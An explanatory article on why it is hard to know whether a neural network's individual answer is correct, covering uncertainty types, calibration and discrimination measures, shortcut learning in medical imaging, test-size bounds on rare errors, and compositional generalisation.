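# Why it is hard to know whether a neural network's answer is correct, and the methods for estimating its uncertainty

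## What would it mean to know that a network's answer is correct?

Uncertainty estimation is the part of machine learning that studies how far a person can rely on an individual output of a trained system. Machine learning means fitting a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Such a program can label thousands of photographs correctly and then get an easy one wrong, and nothing in the wrong label distinguishes it from the right ones. Researchers therefore try to attach a probability, a list of alternatives, a warning, or sometimes a proof to each answer to help a user decide whether to believe it. This matters most when someone acts on a single answer. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of a patient who wants to know how reliable a test result is for her and cares less about its reliability on average.

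### Networks, language models and agents

Most of the systems in question are neural networks. A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. In the basic, feed-forward kind the numbers pass through a fixed sequence of layers, and Platzer (2024), in *Intersymbolic AI*, writes a single layer as

$$x^{(n+1)} = f^{(n)}\left(A^{(n)}x^{(n)} + b^{(n)}\right)$$

Here $x^{(n)}$ is the list of numbers that enters layer $n$. The matrix $A^{(n)}$ holds the weights, which set how strongly each incoming number affects each outgoing one, and $b^{(n)}$ holds the offsets, which are constants the layer adds afterwards. The function $f^{(n)}$ is fixed and nonlinear, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Without it, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a chain of linear steps is itself linear.

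A training program, not a person, sets the individual weights. It runs examples with known answers through the network, measures the error in the output, and works backwards through the layers to find which small change in each weight and offset would reduce that error. It makes those changes and repeats the process a very large number of times. According to Platzer, the largest language models of 2024 had up to a trillion weights.

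A network that reads handwritten digits shows what comes out at the other end. In the classic version that Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, use as an illustration, the input is a list of 28 × 28 numbers, one per pixel, and there are ten possible answers. The final layer produces one raw score per digit, and a raw score can be any number at all. Designers usually convert the scores with a function called softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

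$$\text{softmax}(z)_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's answer is the class with the largest value, and that value is usually used as the network's confidence, as *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes. Softmax outputs sum to one for any scores, even those from an untrained network with random weights. So their resemblance to probabilities is no evidence that 0.67 means a 67% chance of being right.

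A language model works the same way, but with many more classes. A program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand. The network gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the tokens so far. To write an answer, the system picks one, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. Initial training fits these probabilities to text people have written, so they describe which wording is likely, and likely wording can be false. Baptista and colleagues describe the method as prone to errors and having few guarantees.

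Reinforcement learning deals with systems that act. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that interacts with an environment step by step: its policy $\pi$ maps the current state to an action, and a reward function $R$ scores the action taken in that state. The value of a starting state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it keeps to its policy:

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0\right]$$

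*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes immediate reward from long-run value. In chess, a move that gives up the queen may earn no immediate reward but still have a high value because it leads to checkmate. Training needs estimates of value because the true outcome is clear only for moves that end the game. For all other moves, Platzer explains, the algorithm uses an expected payoff computed from experience so far. In many agents, neural networks compute both the action and the value estimate, and either can be wrong.

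### Symbolic and subsymbolic systems

Platzer, a computer scientist at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, puts neural networks and reinforcement learning agents together under the name subsymbolic AI and contrasts them with symbolic AI. A symbolic system, such as a logic prover, has parts that each carry meaning and that combine by stated rules. His example is a small inference about a road:

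$$(\text{rain} \to \text{wet}) \land \neg\text{wet} \to \neg\text{rain}$$

If rain makes the road wet, and the road is not wet, then it is not raining. A reader can check this argument piece by piece without knowing anything about roads, because "if", "and" and "not" have fixed meanings. Planning programs and search-based chess programs also work in steps that a reader can check. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can judge whether "king from e1 to d2" is legal.

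The individual parts of a subsymbolic system have no clear meaning, although the whole produces useful output. Platzer suggests picking one weight from the middle of a network and trying to say what it means and why it has its value. Both are difficult. The weight has that value because it fitted the training examples in combination with all the other weights.

Symbolic systems also have limits. Logic cannot tell from a camera image whether the road is wet, and Platzer would use a neural network for that. A proof shows only that a conclusion follows from the premises someone supplied. For example, "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" imply that Tweety flies, which is false if Tweety is a penguin. But in that case a person can trace the mistake to a specific premise, "birds fly."

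Platzer writes that it is "exceedingly difficult" to know whether a particular answer from a subsymbolic system is right. He ties the difficulty to the lack of small meaningful parts in such systems but gives no further argument of his own. He cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei and colleagues (2016) and *When to Trust AI* by Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), which is about certifying neural networks. He calls the performance of these systems impressive and does not dispute that they are often right. His claim is about individual answers, and he describes knowing whether one is right as difficult rather than impossible.

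### A definition of correctness

To assess the claim one has to say what "right" means. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, start from a ground truth $F^*$, a function that assigns every possible input its correct output, and an input distribution $\mu$, which fixes how often each input turns up. A model $F_\theta$ is then $\alpha$-correct if

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu,\; y \sim F_\theta(x)}\left[\,y = F^*(x)\,\right] \geq \alpha$$

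This means that if we draw a question at random from $\mu$ and run the model on it, the output matches the ground truth with probability at least $\alpha$. The probability also accounts for randomness in the model, since many language models pick tokens partly by chance and can give different answers to the same question.

An exact match is too strict a standard for some tasks. Amit and colleagues give the example of counting the primes up to a given number below one billion. Under the definition above, a count that is off by one is as wrong as a count that is off by a million. They therefore also allow a loss function, which measures from 0 to 1 how far an output is from the truth. A model is $(\alpha, \lambda)$-correct if its loss is at most $\lambda$ with probability at least $\alpha$. Where a question has several acceptable answers, they replace the function that gives the correct answer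 with a relation, which can pair a question with more than one answer.

Outside mathematics, $F^*$ is usually a file of reference answers that people compiled, and such files contain mistakes. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade answers to trivia questions against the references, and one of them then checked a sample by hand. The sample included 50 questions from outside the subset they were studying, 25 that the grader had marked right and 25 that it had marked wrong. Three of the 50 had an incorrect reference answer, and in all three cases the grader had applied the reference correctly and marked the answer wrong.

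Even with a flawless ground truth, $\alpha$-correctness describes only an average. Amit and colleagues give the example of a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that score is an average over randomly drawn questions, and he can't tell from that average whether 42 is correct. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, its probability of being right on Bob's question is either one or zero.

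Suppose the pool holds a hundred questions and the model gets ninety right and ten wrong, the same ten every time. The model is 0.9-correct for a student who draws at random from the hundred, but 0-correct for a student whose homework consists of those ten, because $\mu$ differs between the two students. If Bob has nothing else to go on, and his question does come from the benchmark's distribution, nine to one are reasonable odds that the answer is correct. To do better, he needs a signal that differs between the questions the model gets right and the ones it gets wrong. A confidence score is an attempt at such a signal. It is any number attached to an answer that is meant to rise with the chance that the answer is correct.

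### Two kinds of uncertainty

The definition with $F^*$ works only if every question has a settled answer. Many things people want to predict are not settled, at least at the time of asking, so researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty.

Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin *alea* for dice, is due to chance or ambiguity in the thing predicted. The standard example is a coin toss. Even the best possible model can only give probabilities for heads and tails, so no model can be more than 0.5-correct on a fair coin, even with data from a million more tosses. Epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek *episteme* for knowledge, is due to what the model, or the person, has not learned. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Somebody who knows no Swahili may be exactly as unsure as about the coin, but can look the word up in a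 dictionary and learn that it means head. Bob's doubt about his algebra answer is also epistemic.

Both kinds of uncertainty are often present at once. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of someone who has just been handed a coin. After a few tosses, they don't know whether it is fair or slightly biased. A thousand tosses would nearly remove that doubt, but the next toss would still be just as random. A single probability can hide how much of each kind of uncertainty there is. In a weather example that Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow, a forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% but be very unsure of that figure because she has little data.

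The difference matters when the user can refuse to answer, wait or collect more data, because more data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesian statisticians often argue that someone who must commit to an answer now can ignore the difference. They also divide epistemic uncertainty by its cause. The type of model the designers chose may be unable to represent the truth, or there may be too little training data to identify the best model of that type.

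The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the coin example suggests. Someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict how it would land better than chance, so uncertainty that had looked aleatoric would become epistemic. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction is unambiguous only within a chosen model of the situation. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make a similar point with two classes of objects that overlap when the data include one measurement of each object but separate cleanly when a second is added. More examples with only the first measurement would not have removed the overlap.

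### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two different ways. It has good calibration if the stated numbers agree with the frequency of being right, so that of the answers given 80%, 80% are correct. For Guo and colleagues, a score is perfectly calibrated when the same equation holds at every level of confidence $c$ from 0 to 1:

$$\Pr\left[\,\text{the answer is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c\,\right] = c$$

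Discrimination is the ability of a score to rank correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet. You draw one correct and one wrong answer at random and bet that the correct one has the higher score. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, with ties counting as half a win. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

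Neither good calibration nor a high AUROC implies the other. A system that gets 80 of 100 answers right and assigns 80% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated. But its AUROC is only 0.5, because all 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied. If the system instead assigned 99% to each of the 80 right answers and 98% to each of the 20 wrong ones, every right answer would have higher confidence than every wrong one, and the AUROC would be 1. Its calibration would be poor, though, because all 20 answers given 98% confidence would be wrong.

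Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts a number on the mismatch. Confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, so in a finite sample there are rarely enough answers at exactly 0.83, say, to work out a frequency. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the $n$ answers:

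$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The system that always reports 80% confidence has all its answers in one bin, where accuracy and average confidence are both 0.80, so its ECE is zero. For the system that reports 99% for right answers and 98% for wrong ones, the ECE depends on the bins. If each value has its own bin, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.01 for the 80 right answers and 0.98 for the 20 wrong ones, and the ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.204. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width, which would put both values in the top bin. The average confidence there is 0.988 and the accuracy is 0.80, so the ECE drops to 0.188 for the same answers and scores.

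The constant 80% is useless to Bob because it repeats the average accuracy he already had and gives him no reason to trust one answer over another. The scores of 99% and 98% would mislead him if he took them at face value, but they separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Anyone with a set of checked answers could discover this and relabel 99% as 100% and 98% as zero. This would remove the calibration error and leave AUROC unchanged, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Relabelling cannot make a constant score distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Poor calibration is therefore easier to repair than a failure to separate the two, provided that checked answers are available and resemble the ones to come.

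Some measures combine both properties. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. The system that always reports 80% scores 0.16, and the 99%/98% system scores about 0.19. The first system scores better even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, and a reader who sees only the score would not know this.

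Calibration is also always relative to a group of answers. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show a photograph that an image network misclassified as "typewriter keyboard" with a confidence of 83.14%. This error alone doesn't show that the network is poorly calibrated, since a well-calibrated network would get about 17 in every 100 answers wrong at that confidence. Good calibration over a large group can coexist with poor calibration in its parts. Wang and colleagues describe two versions of a model, one with an accuracy of 50% and the other with 70%, and a confidence score that is always 60%. The ECE is zero for the pooled answers but 0.1 for each version separately. Dividing the answers further, by topic or type of question, makes each group's figure more relevant to a particular answer, but it also leaves fewer answers for estimating that figure, and a group of one contains only a single right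 or wrong answer.

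## Why does a high test score not settle whether one answer is correct?

Bob's question belongs to many groups. It is an algebra question, a word problem, and a question written in his teacher's style. The model may have a different error rate in each group, and the benchmark measured only the rate for algebra as a whole. Suppose five in six benchmark questions are plain equations, of which the model gets 94% right, and the rest are word problems, of which it gets 70% right. The overall score would be 90%, but the error rate on word problems like Bob's would be 30%, three times the average.

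Philosophers of probability call the choice of group the reference class problem, and no general rule settles it. The overall score does put a limit on how bad a group can be, because a group cannot contain more errors than the whole test. If the overall error rate is $e$ and a group makes up a share $s$ of the questions, the group's error rate $e_g$ satisfies

$$e_g \leq \frac{e}{s}$$

If a model gets 10% of the questions wrong overall, it can get at most 20% wrong in a group that makes up half of them. It could get every question wrong in a group that makes up a tenth of them or less.

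Such differences between groups occur in medicine. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict a tumour's molecular features from microscope images of tissue. Accuracy for one feature varied substantially with the status of others. In its announcement of the study, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, the University of Warwick explains this using mutations in the BRAF gene. These often occur together with another feature, microsatellite instability, so a network can predict the mutation by recognising the instability. Among patients who all have the instability, that cue can't separate those with the mutation from those without. For some tasks the networks reached just over 80%, while a prediction from tumour grade alone,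 which pathologists already record, reached about 75%.

### A classifier that learned night instead of rain

Platzer imagines a network that sorts photographs into "raining" and "not raining". The rainy training photos were all taken at night, and the dry ones by day. The network may classify every training photo correctly and still have learned to recognise darkness instead of rain. It will then classify a photo of a dry night as "raining". This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was trained and tested on and those it receives in use.

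Developers usually guard against misleading scores by holding some labelled examples out of training and testing the network on those. This exposes a network that has memorised its training photos, but not one that has learned the darkness rule, because the held-out photos come from the same collection. If 200 of them are half rainy nights and half dry days, a network that detects darkness gets all 200 right, just as one that detects rain does. Suppose that in use half the photos are taken at night, and that it rains in a fifth of the night photos and a fifth of the day photos. The darkness rule is right on the rainy nights (10% of photos) and the dry days (40%), so its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Testing on a handful of dry night photos would have exposed the rule, but the developers would have had to think of taking them.

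Researchers call this kind of error shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines it by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. With $y$ for the correct answer and $\perp$ for statistical independence, the two parts satisfy

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \;\text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \;\text{ in use}$$

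In Platzer's example, the core part is the visible signs of rain and the spurious part is darkness. Among training photos with equally faint signs of rain, the dark ones are the rainy ones, so darkness helps to predict rain in training, but in use it adds nothing to what the signs of rain already show. A predictor that relies on the spurious part has learned a shortcut.

### Ear photographs with the eardrum hidden

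A test of this kind needs data that separate the shortcut from the real signal. In *Towards reliable use of artificial intelligence to classify otitis media*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) created such data by placing a black ellipse over the middle of each picture in three public collections of ear photographs, from Chile, Ohio and Türkiye. They then trained four standard networks to tell healthy ears from diseased ones using the masked pictures. At its largest, the ellipse hid almost all of the eardrum, so a network that relied on clinical signs should do little better than guess.

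The Ohio-trained networks reached an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.95 for ranking diseased ears above healthy ones on held-out Ohio photos. On the masked photos from Chile and Türkiye, they scored between 0.33 and 0.54, around or below chance. The Ohio collection included a group of 117 pictures in one photographic style, all of healthy ears, and a group of 90 in another style, mostly of ears with fluid behind the eardrum. A network could therefore tell many of the diseased ears in that collection from the healthy ones by recognising the photographic style.

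The drop abroad may also be partly due to diseases that were missing from the training photos. Every diseased ear in the Ohio set had fluid behind the eardrum, a condition that neither of the other sets included. The high score on masked Ohio photos is stronger evidence than the drop. It shows that the photos contained enough clues outside the eardrum to produce that score, although it doesn't prove that networks trained on the full photos relied on them. Those networks scored 0.99 or higher on held-out Ohio photos, but these scores don't show how much the networks relied on the eardrum.

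Xu and colleagues found that even the usual safeguard, testing on data from another hospital, can fail. They fitted a simple model to one number per ear photo, the variation in colour saturation, which depends heavily on lighting and camera settings. Trained on the Chilean photos, the model scored 0.89 on photos from Chile, 0.87 on those from Ohio and 0.66 on those from Türkiye. Disease may also affect colour, so the number may not be wholly spurious. Still, the model passed an outside test using only that number, apparently because the Chilean and Ohio collections shared a quirk.

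Held-out data can also be too close to the training data. In the Chilean collection, 52% of the test pictures had a near-duplicate in the training set. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* reports the effect of a similar overlap on a model that screens for eye diseases. When its developers stopped putting the same patient's pictures in both the training and test sets, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.931 to 0.623. In a small check at one clinic, the model was right in 44 of 68 cases.

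### Proposals from 2016

Amodei and colleagues listed distribution shift as one of five research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings fail on noisy ones while remaining highly confident. They wanted systems that often do well on new kinds of input and can detect when they are doing badly. They stressed that developers are likely to have plenty of labelled data during training but little or none from actual use.

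One proposal was to reweight the training examples. If a kind of input is three times as common in use as in training, each example of it counts three times. In general, an input $x$ gets the weight $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, its probability in use divided by its probability in training. The method assumes that the same input has the same chance of each answer in both settings, which nobody can test without labeled examples from use. It also fails when the two settings differ too much. Dry nights have probability zero in Platzer's training set, so their weight would be infinite, and the set has no photos of them to weight.

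Another proposal was to estimate a system's error rate from unlabelled data, meaning questions without known answers, by making assumptions about how errors occur. Suppose three systems answer yes-or-no questions, each does better than chance, and their errors are independent. Two systems with accuracies $a$ and $b$ then agree with probability $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. If every pair agrees 82% of the time, each system must be 90% accurate, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. But if three networks had all learned to detect darkness, their errors would not be independent. They would always agree, and the formula would give each an accuracy of 100%.

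Amodei and colleagues also suggested using models that make assumptions about only some aspects of the data, and training on several different distributions, which one of the researchers had found to help in speech recognition. A system that detects an unfamiliar input could ask a person or act conservatively, although in an emergency there may be no time to ask. They compared these ideas to software contracts, which state the conditions under which a program works. The implicit contract of most machine learning systems is that they perform well if the training and test distributions are identical, a condition they called "difficult to check and rare in practice". Most of their suggestions were untested on large neural networks at the time. Detecting unfamiliar inputs has since become its own research topic, and *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) surveys how methods for particular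 causes of shift apply to particular safety problems.

### How many clean tests a rare error needs

Even if test questions perfectly resemble the questions in use, a test can only detect errors that are common enough to turn up in it. Suppose a system has an error rate of $p$ and its errors are independent. The chance of no error in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest error rate that a clean run leaves plausible, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

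$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. So after 300 tests without a failure, one can state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 tests would be less than 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the error rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. If a person needs a minute to check each answer, that is 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work, and a new version of the model would need new tests.

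Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this kind of arithmetic to test suites that try to provoke harmful output from language models. If a model produces no harmful output on the 520 prompts in one such suite, AdvBench, that is good evidence against a harm rate of 1%, for which 299 prompts would be enough. It is only weak evidence about rarer harms. For someone who starts out thinking that rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 are equally likely, 520 clean prompts lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%. Kaur audited eight suites and found them large enough to test for frequent kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

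These figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Three hundred rewordings of one question are not 300 independent tests, and 300 daytime photos don't test how a network handles photos taken at night. Each group also needs its own bound. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the same rule, used in drug safety, applies to subgroups such as age bands. If none of 3,000 patients taking a drug has a certain side effect, and 30 of them are over 80, the bound is 0.1% for all patients but 10% for those over 80.

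Bob could learn a good deal from a very low error rate. If the overall rate is below one in a million, the inequality above implies that any group making up a thousandth of the questions has an error rate below one in a thousand. Current language models have much higher error rates, even on some questions that most people find easy.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on questions such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout but keep the task and its difficulty. An original was included only if at least three of four people solved it without tools, and people answered the included originals correctly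 90.8% of the time.

Each model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues worked out how often a single try was correct and, from the same answers, the chance that a model would get a whole family right four times over, sixteen correct answers in all. This measure is strict. If a model gets three of the questions right every time and the fourth in five of six tries, the family scores only a third, because just 5 of the 15 ways to pick four tries from six avoid the wrong one. The five best models scored as follows:

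| Model | Single try | All sixteen correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

The average in the last column is 85.8%. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread evenly at a rate of 2.2%, it would have got all sixteen answers correct only about 70% of the time. The actual figure is higher because its errors are concentrated on a few questions, which it gets wrong nearly every time. Its chance of at least one correct answer in four tries was 97.9%, barely higher than on one try, so a user who repeats one of those questions will probably get another wrong answer. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model failed on all six tries, and half from answers that varied between tries.

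Success on similar questions is weak evidence too. In most cases where one of the top twelve models failed a family of four similar questions, it failed exactly one of them and got the other three right on every try. Agreement between models doesn't settle whether an answer is correct either, because different models often fail the same question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question.

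The exam overstates how often models fail on everyday questions, because its writers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed. Refusals and cut-off answers also count as failures, though 95% of the failures were wrong answers. People answered only the original question in each family, and only once, so the last column has no comparable human figure.

### When nobody holds the right answer

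All these tests depend on reference answers, which are hard to get right even for simple questions. Humanity's First Exam had 251 families left after the check with human solvers, and then discarded 115 of them for faults such as ambiguous wording, inaccurate reference answers and variants that changed the task.

Reference answers to hard questions are more often wrong, because fewer people can check them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of expert-level questions, cites an analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse that found about 30% of the test's chemistry and biology answers likely wrong. If that figure is right, a system that answered all of those questions correctly would score about 70% on them, and a system that scored higher would have to give some of the same wrong answers as the test.

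In ordinary use, there is no reference answer to check the model's answer against. A user who had one wouldn't need to ask the model. Sometimes the correct answer becomes known later, as it does for a weather forecast, and people can then measure how often the model was right. Often it becomes known for only some of the cases. If a clinic biopsies only the patients its system flags, it will learn about the false alarms, but may not learn for years about the tumours the system missed. When a question is too hard for any expert, there may be nobody who can check the model's answer.

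Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Anyone can confirm two proposed factors of a large number by multiplying them, and a proof supplied with an answer can make other kinds of answers easy to check too. Bob can check 42 by putting it back into his equation, but a patient can't check a diagnosis this way.

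## Is the trouble that a network's parts have no meaning?

A patient who asked for the full working behind a network's diagnosis would get a very long list of multiplications and additions. Platzer sees the root of the difficulty here. He makes the point in a few sentences, which amount to the following argument:

1. People can check a proof because every symbol in it has a meaning and every step follows a stated rule.
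2. A weight in a neural network has no clear meaning of its own.
3. A network's answer comes entirely from weights and similar numbers, applied to the input.
4. So the answer gives a person nothing to check, and it is very hard to know whether it is right.

The conclusion follows only if checking an answer requires checking how the system arrived at it. Often we can check the answer itself, as Bob does when he puts 42 back into his equation. So the argument applies at most to answers that nobody can check independently, such as the diagnosis.

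A proof can be checked because its lines have meaning and its rules preserve truth, which means that if the earlier lines are true, so is the next one. Without such rules, reasoning with meaningful statements can still go wrong. Someone who relies on "If the road is wet, it is raining" will be mistaken when a street cleaner has just driven past. Nobody has a guarantee that the layers of a network preserve truth. With the weights and enough time, a person could recompute every multiplication behind the diagnosis and find no mistake. That would confirm that the network gives this output for this scan, but not that the patient has the disease.

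Platzer's inference from a dry road to no rain shows how far a proof can take someone. The step is certain, but the report of a dry road may come from an image classifier, and the rule that rain makes the road wet fails in a tunnel. The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is, so

$$\Pr[\text{conclusion false}] \leq \Pr[\text{rule fails}] + \Pr[\text{classifier wrong}]$$

Suppose the classifier is wrong in 4% of the cases where it reports a dry road, and the rule fails in 1% of them. Then the conclusion "it is not raining" is wrong in at most 5% of those cases. The logic adds no errors, but it can't remove the classifier's, so someone still has to find out where the 4% comes from.

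### Three things called compositional

Platzer describes symbolic systems as compositional. In linguistics, as Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models*, explain, this means that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and on how they are put together. In debates about AI, the word can refer to three different things:

- **A mechanism** whose parts each carry meaning. A logic prover has one. A neural network, at the level of single weights, does not.
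- **Behaviour** that combines known pieces in new ways. Someone who has learned "red" and "car" can pick out a red car without ever having seen one.
- **An output** that comes with steps a reader can check, such as a worked solution to an algebra problem.

A system can have one of these without the others. A network might translate every new sentence correctly without ever giving a reason. A student might guess an answer and then write down a valid derivation, which a reader can check even though the answer began as a guess.

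The lack of meaning in a network's individual weights doesn't show that there is nothing to check, because its output can still contain steps that a reader can check. For example, a language model can write out a proof, and a reader can check it just as they would check a logician's proof.

Compositional behaviour would help with the same problem, though it isn't part of the argument. If a system reliably combined what it had learned, tests of the pieces would be evidence about untested combinations. A person who saw it handle "walk", "jump" and "walk twice" could rely on it to handle "jump twice". In Humanity's First Exam, by contrast, a model could get three similar questions right on every try and still fail the fourth.

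### An old dispute about John and Mary

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made such behaviour central to a famous attack on neural networks. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) gives the example that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity. A symbolic system has it automatically because it produces both sentences from the same words and the same rule, but a network could in principle learn one sentence and not the other.

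*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents their argument as a dilemma. Either networks cannot reproduce systematic behaviour, and so fail as models of the human mind, or they reproduce it by implementing a symbolic system, in which case the symbolic system explains the behaviour. Paul Smolensky, the cognitive scientist who popularised the word "subsymbolic" in the 1980s, wrote one of the earliest replies. In his view, meaning in a network belongs to patterns of activity across many units rather than to single units.

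Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain human thought, not to assess whether a network's answers are reliable. But the first half of the dilemma implies a testable prediction about behaviour.

### Learning to jump twice

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) built a miniature language called SCAN for this purpose. It has 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, and the task is to translate each command into a series of actions. For instance, "jump left" means turn left, then jump. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time.

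When networks trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best one got 99.8% of the remaining commands right. When they trained on commands that need up to 22 actions and were tested on longer ones, the best score was 20.8%. In another test, the networks saw "jump" only on its own during training, along with every kind of command for walking, running and looking. The best network got 1.2% of the new commands with "jump" right. A person who knows what "walk twice" and "jump" mean would easily understand "jump twice".

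The networks did much better on the same test with "turn left" in place of "jump", getting about 90% correct. Even so, one network failed on "jump right and turn left", a mistake that would have been hard to predict because it had handled the harder command "jump right and turn left twice" correctly.

Six years later, the same two researchers reported a network that passed the "jump" test (Lake and Baroni, 2023, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*). They used a standard transformer, the design behind today's language models. For their main experiment, they trained it on 100,000 small puzzles, each with its own made-up language, to teach it to work out new words from a few examples. They then gave the network and 25 people the same new puzzle. People answered 80.7% of the questions correctly, and the network, whose training deliberately included human-like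 mistakes, answered 82.4% correctly. On the SCAN "jump" test, a version of the method had an error rate of 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same design with ordinary training.

But the new method failed on every SCAN command longer than those in training. The researchers concluded that the method helps when a new task resembles the practice tasks. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the model struggles with rules that differ even slightly from those it practised on, and they consider the 1988 challenge unmet. Both sides agree that this network's success depends on how close a question is to its training. A user who sees only the answer usually can't tell how close it is.

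### How errors add up over many steps

With large language models, researchers began to study the question through arithmetic and puzzles instead of miniature languages. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time, and that its accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew. They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step.

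They gave a mathematical reason to expect failure on long problems. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of an error at each step, and let $c$ be the largest chance that a wrong intermediate result becomes right again at the next step. The chance $s_n$ of being right after $n$ steps then satisfies

$$s_n \leq (1-\varepsilon)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1 - s_{n-1})$$

The first term covers a right result that stays right, and the second covers a wrong one that recovers. With an error rate of 1% and no recovery, the chance of a correct result is 37% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. As the chain grows, the upper limit on this chance approaches $c/(c+\varepsilon)$. Dziri and colleagues expected $c$ to be tiny, since a wrong number rarely turns into the right one by luck. But a model that rereads its work and repairs mistakes could make $c$ larger. With the same 1% error rate and a 9% chance of repairing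 an error at each step, the upper limit would approach 90%.

The argument is valid, but how much it matters in practice depends on $\varepsilon$ and $c$, and both can change with better models. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many steps of a simple task models could complete in one turn. Each step involved looking something up and combining it with earlier results. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, Claude-4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Models that didn't write out their reasoning could complete only a few. If errors were independent and permanent, a model would need an error rate of about one in 3,100 steps to have even odds of completing 2,176 steps correctly.

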